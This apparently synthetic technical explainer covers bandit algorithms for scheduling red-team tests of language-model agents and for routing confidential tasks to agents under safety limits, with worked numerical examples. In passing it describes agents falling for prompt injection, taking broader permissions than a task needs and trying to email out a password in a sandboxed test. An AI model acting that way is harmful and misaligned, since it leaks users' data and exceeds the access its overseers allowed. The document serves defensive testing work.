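# Bandit methods for scheduling security tests and routing tasks to agents under safety constraints

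## Two allocation problems and the algorithms used for them

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options whose results it learns only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide coins between finding out which machine pays best and playing the one that looks best so far. Websites use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements and news stories. In AI security, the algorithms have two uses, deciding which security test to run next on a limited budget and deciding which AI agent should receive a task when a bad choice could do harm.

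The first problem arises when a team red-teams a language model, which means testing it by deliberately trying to make it fail. Suppose the team has a dozen kinds of failure to look for and can run 1,000 tests. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system for this situation. Its default list has 12 risk categories, including hallucination, prompt injection (text from an outside source overrides the instructions that the model should follow) and permission creep (an agent takes broader access than its task needs). One language model writes each test, the model or agent under test responds, and another language model judges whether the response was a failure. An even split would give each category about 83 tests, but if nearly all the failures were in two categories, most of those tests would find nothing. If the team instead used all its remaining tests on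 the first category that produced a failure, it might never test the others properly.

The task-routing problem arises, for example, when a company's staff send tasks to a shared AI system. Some tasks involve public material, others patient records or unsigned contracts. A router decides which of several models or agents handles each request. A few agents run on the company's own machines; the others belong to outside providers and differ in price and skill. The company does not know in advance which agent does which kind of work well, and sending a confidential contract to all of them to find out would expose the contract to outside providers. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a router meant for such mixes of local and external models. Its sample configuration for health care sends sensitive requests only to models on the organisation's own premises.

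### Arms, context, reward and regret

Bandit researchers call each option an arm. In the testing problem the arms are the risk categories, and in the routing problem they are the agents. Each round, the algorithm picks one arm and receives a reward, the number it tries to make large. CART's rule for picking categories uses about the plainest reward possible: 1 if the test found a failure, 0 if it did not. (The judge also grades the severity of every failure, but the rule that picks the next category counts only how many there were.)

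Rewards for routing usually combine quality and price. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a weighted cost from a weighted quality score, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and lets the user set the weights. With weights of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on cost, an answer of quality 0.9 from a model at the top of the price scale gets a reward of 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52. An answer of quality 0.7 at a tenth of that price gets 0.56 − 0.02 = 0.54, so the cheaper model scores slightly higher. The algorithm will ignore anything the designer leaves out of the reward, and this formula has no term for a leaked document.

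The context is the information available to the router before it assigns a task, such as the task's type and sensitivity. It matters because agents are good at different things. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives an example in which Cohere Small does better on college chemistry questions and LLaMa-13B does better on questions about US foreign policy. A router that always used the model with the better overall average would use the weaker model for every question in one of those subjects. A contextual bandit is an algorithm whose choice depends on the context.

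In these problems, unlike in ordinary machine learning, the algorithm observes only the result of the arm it chose. Wei and colleagues point out that most routers learn offline, from logs that record how every candidate model answered every prompt. A live router has no such log, because it sends each task to one agent and can't observe how the others would have done. So it sometimes has to explore, which means choosing an arm to learn about it even though another arm looks better.

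Regret is the usual measure of how much reward is lost to exploration. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) defines it as the amount lost by not playing the best arm at every step. Suppose three agents succeed on 90%, 80% and 70% of tasks. If a router gives each agent 100 tasks, the expected total is 240 successes. Sending all 300 tasks to the best agent would give an expected 270, so the regret is 30. For a contextual bandit, the comparison is with the best arm for each particular case. Nobody running a real system can compute regret, because it depends on the true averages that the algorithm is estimating. Researchers use it in proofs about how fast losses can grow.

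### UCB1

The most obvious rule, called greedy, is to always pick the arm with the best average so far. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, simulate three arms with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and find that the greedy rule does not always settle on the best one. If the worst arm succeeds on its first two tries, its estimate stays above the starting estimates of the others, and the algorithm keeps picking it without ever collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. A common fix, epsilon-greedy, picks an arm at random in a fixed share of rounds. This allows the algorithm to correct such mistakes, but it never stops trying arms that are almost certainly bad, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

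Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, showed that a simple rule does much better. They named it UCB1, after the upper confidence bound, the highest value of an arm's average that is still plausible given the data. The slides by Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, write the rule out in two steps. Play every arm once. After that, always play the arm with the highest value of

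score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of those rounds that went to this arm, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The added term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as an arm produces more results and grows slowly while the algorithm tries other arms, so no arm is permanently abandoned. The algorithm can therefore choose an arm either because it has done well or because too little is known about it to rule out that it would do well. The size of the bonus comes from a standard inequality on averages. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a given number of results, the probability that an arm's true average lies above its score after t rounds is at most 1/t⁴. After 32 rounds that is about one in a million, so the score is a very generous estimate of how high the true average could plausibly be.

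Suppose, then, that a team has run 32 tests in three categories (the figures are invented). Category A has shown 2 failures in 20 tests, category B 1 in 2, and category C 6 in 10. Since the team is looking for failures, a failure counts as a reward of 1. The UCB1 scores are:

- A: 0.10 + √(2 ln 32 / 20) = 0.10 + 0.59 = 0.69
- B: 0.50 + √(2 ln 32 / 2) = 0.50 + 1.86 = 2.36
- C: 0.60 + √(2 ln 32 / 10) = 0.60 + 0.83 = 1.43

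UCB1 runs the next test in category B, although category C has the highest observed failure rate, because B's two tests are too few to estimate its failure rate reliably. B's score of 2.36 is impossible as a failure rate, but UCB1 uses the scores only to rank the categories. If the next three tests in B all pass, B has 1 failure in 5 tests and its score falls to 1.39. C's score has by then risen to 1.44, so UCB1 switches to C after using three tests to check B's promising early result.

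Auer and colleagues proved that the regret of UCB1 grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that no algorithm can improve on logarithmic growth in the long run. However, the guarantee is loose at the scale of a test budget. It limits UCB1 to about 8 ln n / Δ² plays of an inferior arm in n rounds, where Δ is the gap between that arm's average and the best one. With 1,000 tests and a gap of 0.2, this limit is roughly 1,380 plays, which is more than the whole budget. For a team with 1,000 tests, the theorem is mainly a reason to think the design is sound, and experiments are needed to show how well UCB1 uses those tests. In the original simulations, a variant with a smaller bonus did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly every case, though Auer and colleagues could not prove a similar bound for it.

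### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is an older method with the same goal. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average. In each round it draws one value from each arm's distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. An arm with little data has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and is played, while an arm that has clearly performed poorly almost never is.

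For rewards of 0 or 1 the convenient choice of distribution is the Beta distribution, because updating it takes nothing more than counting. CART uses it in this form: a category with f failures and p passes has the belief

Beta(f + 1, p + 1)

whose mean is (f + 1) / (f + p + 2) and whose spread narrows as results accumulate. The two added ones are the prior, the belief held before any results from the present setting. Beta(1, 1) treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each new failure adds one to the left-hand number, each pass adds one to the right-hand number, and the other categories stay as they were.

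The table sets the two algorithms side by side on the same 32 tests.

| Category | Failures / tests | UCB1 score | Belief | Mean of belief | Chance that Thompson sampling picks it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 / 20 | 0.69 | Beta(3, 19) | 0.14 | 0.06% |
| B | 1 / 2 | 2.36 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 38% |
| C | 6 / 10 | 1.43 | Beta(7, 5) | 0.58 | 62% |

UCB1 is certain to choose B. Thompson sampling is most likely to choose C, which has the better record, but it chooses B with a probability of more than a third and almost never chooses A. Each of these probabilities is the chance, given the results so far, that the category has the highest failure rate of the three. Russo and colleagues make the same point with larger numbers. Two arms have had 1,000 tries each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had 5 tries with 2 successes. The greedy rule would stay with the first arm indefinitely.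 Epsilon-greedy would give the other two equal shares of its random tries, though the arm with 400 successes is almost certainly not the best. Thompson sampling picks the first, second and third arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

Both algorithms need other rules to run a whole test programme. CART uses Thompson sampling to allocate tests among categories, but it first tries every category once, reserves one test in four for adapting a known case, and picks the attack style within a category at random. A separate rule makes the test-writing model vary the role, language or format of each new test, because a category where one trick works would otherwise fill up with copies of that trick.

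### Linear contextual bandits

UCB1 and Thompson sampling in these forms keep one record per arm, which is adequate for a dozen test categories but too coarse for routing. An agent's record on press releases may be a poor predictor of how it handles contracts, and keeping a separate record for every combination of agent and task type would leave most records nearly empty.

A linear contextual bandit deals with this by describing each task as a list of numbers, x, and learning for each agent a list of weights, θ, that turns the description into a predicted reward. The best-known version is LinUCB, from *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010). It gives each arm the score

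score = xᵀθ + α √(xᵀ M⁻¹ x)

and plays the arm with the highest. The left-hand term is the predicted reward: multiply each feature of the task by its weight and add up. The right-hand term is again a bonus for uncertainty. M is a matrix that records which kinds of task the agent has already handled, and the bonus is large when the new task is unlike those. The constant α sets how much exploration to do. After each task the algorithm adds the task's description to the M of the agent that did it and refits that agent's weights.

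For example, suppose the description is (1, 0) for an ordinary task and (0, 1) for a confidential one, and α is 1. An agent has done 30 ordinary tasks, 27 of them well, and 3 confidential tasks, 2 of them well. M starts with 1s on its diagonal, so its diagonal entries are now 31 and 4. The predicted reward is 27/31 ≈ 0.87 for an ordinary task and 2/4 = 0.50 for a confidential one, with bonuses of 1/√31 ≈ 0.18 and 1/√4 = 0.50. Adding each bonus to its predicted reward gives the agent a score of 1.05 on ordinary tasks and 1.00 on confidential ones. A new agent with no record would also score 0 + 1 = 1.00 on the confidential task.

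With real tasks, the description is usually a long list of numbers computed from the text of the request, so the algorithm can apply what it learns from one request to similar ones. Poon, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits Under Unstructured Context Evolution*, use LinUCB with such descriptions to choose among language models during a conversation. The user marks each answer as satisfactory or not. After an unsatisfactory answer, the request changes in response to that answer and the algorithm chooses again, without trying to predict how the conversation will go. They prove that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks over time. To simplify the analysis, they assume that the chance of satisfaction is a linear function of the description.

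Sharing evidence across tasks creates a risk in a security setting. A summary of a press release and a summary of a merger agreement can look much alike as text, so unless sensitivity is one of the features, good results on the press release will raise the predicted reward for the merger agreement.

### Failures to find and failures to avoid

Scheduling security tests and routing tasks to agents, treated so far as one problem, differ in the consequences of a failure. CART runs its tool-using agents with imitation tools for files, email, web access and shell commands, which record what the agent tried to do and return fixed observations. If the agent tries to email out a password, the tool records the attempt without sending anything, and the team has found the kind of failure it was looking for. As long as the isolation holds, a failure therefore counts as a reward in testing. But when a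 live router sends a real contract to an agent that mishandles it, the contract is lost.

The figures in the three-category example could also be the records of three agents in service: agent A has failed on 2 of 20 tasks, agent B on 1 of 2, and agent C on 6 of 10. A success now counts as the reward, so the averages become 0.90, 0.50 and 0.40. The bonuses don't change because they depend only on the number of tries, and the UCB1 scores are 1.49, 2.36 and 1.23. UCB1 picks B, as it did when the goal was to find failures, because B has been tried only twice. In the test laboratory that choice risks one wasted test, but in the live system it gives somebody's task to an agent that has failed half the time when one with a 90% success rate is available. Thompson sampling reduces this risk because it would send about 94% of tasks to A, 6% to B and almost none to C. But 6% of a hospital's requests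 is still a good many, and the algorithm counts a clumsy summary and a leaked record as equal failures.

Penalizing leaks heavily in the reward, for example by scoring each one as −100, helps the algorithm avoid an agent after it has leaked. It does little to prevent the first leak, because the algorithm may choose an agent with no record due to an uncertainty bonus or a prior that treats the agent as promising. The clinical trials for which Thompson sampling was first proposed have the same problem, since some patients must receive the worse treatment before anyone knows it is worse. Live routing needs a way to limit exploration before a leak occurs.

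The company can set an agent's prior from its record in several hundred isolated tests. It can also use that record to bar the agent from certain work, for instance by keeping an agent that often falls for prompt injection away from any task that involves reading outside documents. Exclusion seems the safer use. Zhang and colleagues warn that their failure rates describe what the test procedure discovered and do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment, because the procedure searches for weak spots. An agent with 30 failures in 100 adaptive tests may fail far less often in ordinary work, so the raw counts would make a poor prior.

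### What "safety-constrained policy bandit" can mean

People sometimes call a router with such limits a "safety-constrained policy bandit", but the term is not settled. Researchers who work on the underlying mathematics use other names. Chen (2024), in *Constrained Learning in the Bandit Setting*, describes stochastic bandits with constraints, in which every arm has both a reward and a safety risk. *Safety by Design* (2026) has "realized-cost constraints" in its subtitle and cites earlier work on linear bandits "under safety constraints". The term also covers two rather different designs, because "policy" can mean the algorithm's rule for choosing the next arm, as it does for Auer and colleagues, or a company's security rule about who may see what.

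In one allocation problem, the algorithm may choose any arm but must keep some measured harm below a limit. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) formulates routing as a constrained contextual bandit. The router tries to keep costs down while ensuring, with high probability, that at least a set share of all responses satisfies the user. It can fall back on a model already known to satisfy users more often than the target requires. If the target is 95% over 1,000 requests, this kind of limit permits 50 unsatisfactory answers. Permitting some failures is reasonable for poor answers but probably wrong for leaks of patient data. Other, stricter limits apply to each choice rather than to the total.

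In the other design, rules remove agents from consideration before any learning takes place. The agents that remain form the eligible set. The router of Liu and colleagues first examines each request with up to thirteen kinds of detector. Some are simple checks, such as for keywords or the user's access rights, and others are small neural networks that look for features such as personal information. The operator writes rules that combine the detectors' results, and each rule has its own list of permitted models. A privacy rule might list only the models on the premises. A selection method then picks a model from the list, and Thompson sampling with Beta beliefs is one of the thirteen methods available. Under such a privacy rule, the bandit cannot send a patient record to an outside provider as an experiment, because no outside provider is among its arms. This protection depends on the detectors'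 accuracy. If the personal-information detector misses a record, the request falls under another rule with a longer list, and the bandit can send it to models that should never see it.

Shrinking the set of eligible agents also changes what regret measures. *Symphony-Coord* (2026) uses a linear contextual bandit to choose among agents on a shortlist, and its analysis assumes that the best agent for the task is always on the list. A privacy rule will often break that assumption on purpose, because the most capable agent may be an outside one that the rule excludes. Regret within the eligible set can then be close to zero while the company gives up a good deal of quality on every confidential task. Learning within the set cannot reduce that loss, because it comes from the rule itself.

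The rules can also leak information. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) observes that when a routing decision depends on a request's sensitivity, the decision is a sign of that sensitivity. Someone who can read the logs or bills, but not the requests, can learn from the choice of model which users have been asking about sensitive topics.

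## Theory: what a test budget should aim for

UCB1 and Thompson sampling keep regret low. In a test programme, that means finding nearly as many failures as a team would find by running every test in the category that fails most often. Few teams want this, because the hundredth failure from one known flaw adds little to the first, and because teams usually test to decide something, such as whether to release the system or what to repair.

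Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain the difference with two kinds of trial. In a clinical trial for a severe disease, every bad choice made while learning harms a patient. A cosmetics firm compares formulas for a cream before it sells any, so only the formula it finally picks matters. For trials like the firm's, the paper uses simple regret, which is the gap between the average reward of the best arm and that of the arm the algorithm recommends at the end.

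Security testing in isolation resembles the cream trial, and an algorithm designed for the clinic can do badly there. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz prove that the lower an algorithm's guaranteed regret during testing, the higher its simple regret can be afterwards. UCB1 gives few tests to arms that look inferior, so if the best arm does badly in its first tests, it can go unrecognized for a long time. UCB1's simple regret therefore shrinks no faster than a power of the number of tests, while under an equal split it shrinks exponentially. This result applies to large budgets. In their simulations with small and moderate budgets, algorithms designed for low regret sometimes recommended better arms than an equal split did. UCB1 may therefore still be reasonable for 1,000 tests, but it should be judged by its simple regret rather than its regret during testing.

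### Four goals and four allocations

Suppose a team has 1,000 tests for an agent with four kinds of failure (the figures are invented). A flaw is one underlying cause of failures, such as obeying any text that claims to come from an administrator. Each test triggers at most one flaw. The last four columns show the theoretical division of the tests for each of four goals if the team already knew the failure rates. A real algorithm has to approach these allocations using its own test results.

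| Category | Failure rate | Flaws | Most failures | Most distinct flaws | Above or below a 10% limit | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 40% | 1 | 1,000 | 11 | 9 | 490 |
| Permission creep | 35% | 1 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 490 |
| Hallucination | 20% | 40, at 0.5% each | 0 | 926 | 81 | 15 |
| Biased advice | 7% | 1 | 0 | 50 | 897 | 5 |

The "most failures" column is the ordinary bandit goal. It maximises

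E[X₁ + X₂ + … + X_T]

where T is the budget, X_t is the 0-or-1 reward from test t, and E means the expected value. Running every test on prompt injection yields about 400 failures, all from one flaw. That could suit a team collecting examples to train a filter, but it would leave the other 42 flaws undiscovered.

### Finding distinct flaws

A team that wants a list of things to repair should maximise the expected number of different flaws it finds:

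Σ_i Σ_b [1 − (1 − p_ib)^n_i]

Here n_i is the number of tests in category i, and p_ib is the chance that one of those tests triggers flaw b. The expression in brackets is the chance that the flaw appears at least once. In the example, the best allocation finds about 42.6 of the 43 flaws on average. An equal split finds about 31.6, because it gives hallucination only 250 tests.

*Scheduling Black-box Mutational Fuzzing* (Woo, 2013) applies this goal to fuzzing, which tests software by running it on many automatically altered inputs. The model is based on the weighted coupon collector's problem, which asks how many boxes of cereal someone must buy to get every coupon in a set when some coupons are rarer than others. Each test is a box and each bug is a coupon, but the tester doesn't know how rare each bug is. Woo argues that no scheduler can solve this problem well in general, because any two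 search methods perform equally when averaged over all possible problems. A scheduler therefore has to assume something about the programs that occur in practice.

Woo also estimates that after n runs of one program on one starting input, the chance that the next run produces a new outcome is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is too optimistic when an arm has many rare flaws. In the example, the limit after 100 hallucination tests would be 3%, but the true chance of a new flaw is still about 12%. The 3/n rule is valid for an outcome the tester specified beforehand, but which outcomes count as new depends on the results so far. Woo treats the estimate as a heuristic and also tries versions that count the bugs already found.

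A better-founded estimate counts the flaws that have appeared exactly once. If many have, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this idea while breaking Enigma ciphers, and Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, built a bandit algorithm on it. Their Good-UCB algorithm picks the arm with the highest value of

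score = (flaws seen exactly once) / n + C √(ln(4t) / n)

where n is the number of tests of that arm, t is the number of the current round, and C sets the amount of exploration. After 100 tests of each category, hallucination would typically have about 12 flaws seen once, so its estimate is 0.12. Prompt injection would have one flaw seen about 40 times, so its estimate is 0. An ordinary bandit would prefer prompt injection by 0.40 to 0.20.

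Their original problem was the security of power grids. Operators may have more than 100,000 possible faults and only minutes to simulate them, and the dangerous faults are rare. They also use a simplified model with many equally likely items to calculate how much time an equal split wastes. Suppose 20% of the items from one source and 2% of the items from each of three others are dangerous, and the operator wants undiscovered dangerous items to make up less than 1% of every source. By their formulas, an equal split needs about 2.4 times as many draws as the best schedule.

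Both analyses assume that different arms reveal different flaws, which is doubtful for language models. An agent that obeys instructions in retrieved documents may fail tests for prompt injection and for permission creep because of the same weakness. When arms overlap, a scheduler that always chooses the arm most likely to reveal something new can find less on average than one following another plan, even if it knows all the probabilities. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier give an example in which that rule finds 1.40 items on average in two draws and a different plan finds 1.44.

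### Sorting categories by a risk limit

For a release decision, the team may only need to know which categories exceed an acceptable failure rate. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare this to an exam, which anyone can pass or fail, as opposed to a contest for the top places. With a limit τ and a tolerance ε, the goal is to minimise

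P(some arm with μ ≥ τ + ε ends up below the limit, or some arm with μ < τ − ε ends up above it)

where μ is the arm's true failure rate. Mistakes about arms within ε of the limit carry no penalty.

Their algorithm, APT, tests each arm once and then always picks the arm with the lowest value of

√n × (|observed failure rate − τ| + ε)

This makes the number of tests each arm gets roughly inversely proportional to its squared distance from the limit. With a limit of 10% and ε at 0, biased advice is 3 points from the limit and hallucination is 10 points away, so biased advice gets about eleven times as many tests. The team can stop testing at any time and can set a different limit for each category.

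Nine tests are very few for prompt injection, and all nine would pass about one time in a hundred. If they did, the value for prompt injection would be √9 × 0.10 = 0.30, lower than the √897 × 0.03 = 0.90 for biased advice, so the algorithm would give prompt injection the next test.

Locatelli and colleagues prove that the chance of an error falls exponentially with T/H, where H is the sum of 1/(|μ − τ| + ε)² over the arms, and that no algorithm can improve on this except in the constants. The constants are so large that in the example, where H is about 1,238, their upper bound would require more than 200,000 tests to guarantee a chance of error below 5%. The theorem supports the way APT divides a budget, but a team can't use it to choose the size of the budget.

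### Finding the worst category

Sometimes the team can afford to repair only one category and wants to pick the worst. Researchers call this best-arm identification, since the arm with the highest average reward is here the category with the highest failure rate. Qin (2023), in *Open Problem*, sets out two versions. With a fixed budget, the goal is to minimise

P(chosen arm ≠ arm with the highest μ)

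With fixed confidence, the goal is to minimise the expected number of tests while keeping the probability of a wrong answer below a chosen δ for every possible set of failure rates.

Either way, most tests should go to the leading candidates, because the hard part is telling them apart. With 490 tests each for prompt injection and permission creep, the team would choose the wrong one about 5% of the time, compared with about 12% under an equal split. However, their failure rates differ by only 5 percentage points, so choosing the wrong one is a small loss. Simple regret accounts for the size of that loss, while error probability does not.

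For the fixed-confidence version, *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) calculates the ideal proportions of tests and gives an algorithm, Track-and-Stop, that estimates them as it runs and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Its optimality guarantee holds in the limit of very high confidence. Exact ties need separate treatment. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) modifies Track-and-Stop for cases where the tester knows how many arms tie for first place, which a security team will rarely know.

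Test budgets are usually fixed, and the theory for fixed budgets is weaker. A common method is Successive Rejects, which runs K − 1 phases for K arms. In each phase it tests all remaining arms equally often, then drops the one that looks worst by the chosen measure. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes Successive Rejects as optimal up to a logarithmic factor. But in 2023 Qin listed as an open problem whether any adaptive method always does at least as well as an equal split. An equal split is therefore a serious alternative, and an experiment that leaves it out shows little about whether an adaptive method is worth using.

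### Repaired flaws and changed systems

In testing, an arm's average reward falls as the team finds flaws, even if nobody changes the system, whereas ordinary bandit theory assumes it stays the same. The chance that the next hallucination test reveals a new flaw starts at 20%, drops to about 12% after 100 tests and is under 2% after 500. On average, the first flaw takes 5 tests to find, and the last of the 40 takes another 200 after the 39th. The blog post *How Long Must I Test* quotes fuzzing researchers who say each new vulnerability comes at "an exponential cost". It also points out that they give two explanations, one based on some bugs being much rarer than others and one that would hold even if all bugs were equally likely.

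Schedulers that reward every failure don't account for this decline. The fuzzer in *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (Luo, Herrera and colleagues, 2024) needed a correction for rarely reached code because Thompson sampling alone kept selecting the same inputs.

A repair makes the drop sudden. Suppose the team finds 40 failures in 100 prompt-injection tests and fixes the flaw behind them. The estimate of the category's failure rate is still Beta(41, 61), with a mean of 0.40, and it would take 103 clean tests to bring the mean down to 0.20. Until then, Thompson sampling would often choose prompt injection over hallucination, even though the team has fixed the only known prompt-injection flaw. The simplest remedy is to reset the category's record after a repair. The team should still run some tests in that category, since the repair may be incomplete.

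Updates can also raise failure rates. A new version of the underlying model may bring back an old flaw or introduce one in a category that had none. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* states that its formula for bug discovery depends on the usual assumptions that the product does not change during fuzzing and that the fuzzer has no major configuration changes. A team that tests a frequently updated agent can't make either assumption.

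Two common adjustments reduce the influence of old results. Discounting multiplies all past counts by a factor slightly below 1 before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.99, a result loses half its weight after 69 further tests. A sliding window uses only the most recent results, say the last 200. Under both methods, a category that nobody has tested lately becomes uncertain again, so the bandit eventually returns to it.

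However, both also discard good evidence when nothing has changed. If the team knows when updates happen, it seems better to discount only then. The team might clear the counts after a change of model and halve them after a small change to the agent's instructions, so 2 failures and 18 passes would become 1 and 9. Continuous discounting makes more sense for a model that an outside provider may alter without notice.

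### Severity and failures nobody has seen

All four goals so far treat failures as equally bad. Suppose an agent gives curt replies in 30% of tests and leaks a patient record in 0.2%. A scheduler that counts failures will spend nearly all its tests on curt replies. The obvious remedy is to multiply each failure by a severity weight and maximise

E[s₁X₁ + s₂X₂ + … + s_T X_T]

where s_t is the severity of the failure that test t looks for. With a severity of 1 for a curt reply and 1,000 for a leak, the expected values per test are 0.30 and 2.0, and the scheduler correctly prefers to test for leaks.

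But the scheduler has to estimate the 0.2% leak rate from test results. There is an 82% chance that the first 100 leak tests all pass. If they do, the observed leak rate is zero, and a scheduler that relies on observed averages will assign no value to leak tests, whether the severity weight is 1,000 or higher.

A prior prevents this, but until a leak appears, the allocation depends almost entirely on two guesses, the prior and the severity weight. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the estimated probability of a leak after n clean tests is 1/(n + 2). Multiplied by the severity of 1,000, it stays above the 0.30 for curt replies until the team has run more than 3,300 clean leak tests. With a severity of 100, about 330 would have been enough.

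A measurement that differs between categories before anything has failed would help, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. Each prompt has some probability of producing a harmful behaviour, even if a single answer does not show it. Testers can estimate that probability by sampling many answers to the prompt or, with less computation, from the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful answer. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line, on a transformed scale, to the ten highest probabilities in a test set and extend it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

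Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to estimate the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. So two categories with no failures in an ordinary test could still have quite different estimated risks. However, the forecasts depend on a handful of extreme prompts, and those for the single riskiest prompt were too low 34% of the time. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompt as the testers did, which an attacker who adapts to the system will not do. The cheaper measurement also needs the model's output probabilities, which a team may not be able to get from an outside provider.

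### How many clean tests are enough

A clean record also supports a limited claim by itself. If a category's true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the team needs this probability to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this gives 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the team needs 299 clean tests. For small p the answer is close to 3/p, which is the 3/n rule that Woo borrowed. Supporting a claim of 0.1% takes 2,995 tests, and supporting one in a million takes about three million. If one test fails, the team needs 473 tests in total to support the 1% claim.

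The standard is hard for good systems to meet. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests, and even an agent with a rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance. A 1% limit may also be far too high, since an agent just below it would fail nearly 10,000 times in a million requests.

The assumption that the tests are independent is the most likely to fail. If the 299 tests are rewordings of 30 basic cases, and all versions of a case pass or fail together, the team has only 30 results, which support a claim that the failure rate is below 9.5%. If the judge misses half the failures, the lowest failure rate that a clean record on 299 independent tests can rule out doubles to about 2%. The tests must also resemble the use that the claim is about, and tests that an algorithm chose based on earlier results generally do not.

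By this calculation, showing that the failure rate is below 1% in each of CART's 12 default categories would take 12 × 299 = 3,588 clean tests. An even split of 1,000 tests, 83 per category, can only show that each category's failure rate is below about 3.5%, even if every test passes. Pooling those 1,000 clean results would show that the failure rate over that particular mix is below 0.3%, but not that every category's rate is that low. A category with a 3% failure rate would still have an 8% chance of passing all 83 of its tests.

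With 12 claims, the team is also more likely to be wrong about at least one. If every category had a failure rate of exactly 1%, the chance that at least one would pass all 299 tests would be 46%. To keep that chance below 5%, the team would need 546 clean tests per category, or 6,552 in all.

A bandit that searches for failures moves away from categories that keep passing, so on its own it will not test them enough to bound their failure rates. A team that wants to make a claim about every category should therefore set a minimum number of tests for each and let the bandit allocate the rest. With 12 categories and 1,000 tests, a minimum of 59 per category uses 708 tests and leaves 292 for the search. If every test in a category passes, the team can then claim with 95% confidence that the category's failure rate is below 5%.

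It is also better to account for severity in the minimum number of tests per category than in the reward, because the minimum does not depend on anyone having seen a failure. The team might require 299 tests in each of the two most dangerous categories and 29 in each of the other ten. If the tests find no failures, those counts are enough to claim failure rates below 1% and 10%, respectively. These minimums use 888 of the 1,000 tests and leave 112.

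These claims may no longer hold after a substantial update. Discounting older results cannot keep the claims current, because a factor of 0.99 applied after every test limits the total weight of evidence to the equivalent of 100 tests, or about 8 for each of 12 categories. That may be enough to guide a search, but a team that wants to repeat its 1% claim for a new model has to run the 299 tests again.

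## Theory: what can be guaranteed while trying out agents

A live router's bad choices can harm people, so researchers have designed bandit algorithms that keep losses or harm within a stated limit while they learn. The loosest limits apply only to the final total, and the strictest apply to the actual result of every task.

Suppose a company has 10,000 tasks and a fallback agent that succeeds on 90% of them (all figures for this company are invented). The company already knows that the fallback agent is safe enough, so the router can use it whenever no other agent is. The company wants to try a new agent it knows nothing about, and it will accept 5% fewer successes than the fallback would achieve. The router has to allow for the new agent failing every time. The table shows how many of the first 100 tasks the router could then give to the new agent.

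| Kind of limit | What must hold | Most trials in the first 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Over all 10,000 tasks, at least 8,550 expected successes | 100 |
| Cumulative | After every t tasks, at least 0.855 t expected successes so far | 5 |
| Stage-wise | Every task goes to an agent with an expected success rate of at least 0.855 | 0 |
| Realised | The actual result of every task is acceptable with high probability | 0 |

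### Long-term budgets

A long-term budget caps the total harm over the whole period:

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T ≤ B

where T is the number of tasks, c_t is the harm done in task t and B is the budget. Researchers call this problem "bandits with knapsacks", after the puzzle of filling a bag with the most valuable items it can hold. In the version that Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins introduced in 2013, every choice brings a reward and uses up resources, and the game ends when a resource runs out.

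Primal-dual methods deal with the budget by putting a price on harm, λ. The router picks the agent with the highest value of

score = (highest plausible success rate) − λ × (lowest plausible harm rate)

and then adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (c_t − B/T))

Here η sets how fast the price moves. The price rises when harm occurs faster than the budget allows and falls when it occurs more slowly. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of tasks, good algorithms for this problem keep regret to roughly √T.

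Suppose the company allows 100 incidents in its 10,000 tasks, a rate of 1%. The fallback succeeds on 90% of tasks and causes an incident in 0.5%. The new agent succeeds on 95% and causes an incident in 3%. With a penalty of 2 per incident, both agents score 0.89, since 0.90 − 2 × 0.005 = 0.89 and 0.95 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.89. The penalty therefore settles near 2, and the new agent gets about a fifth of the tasks, which gives an average incident rate of 1%.

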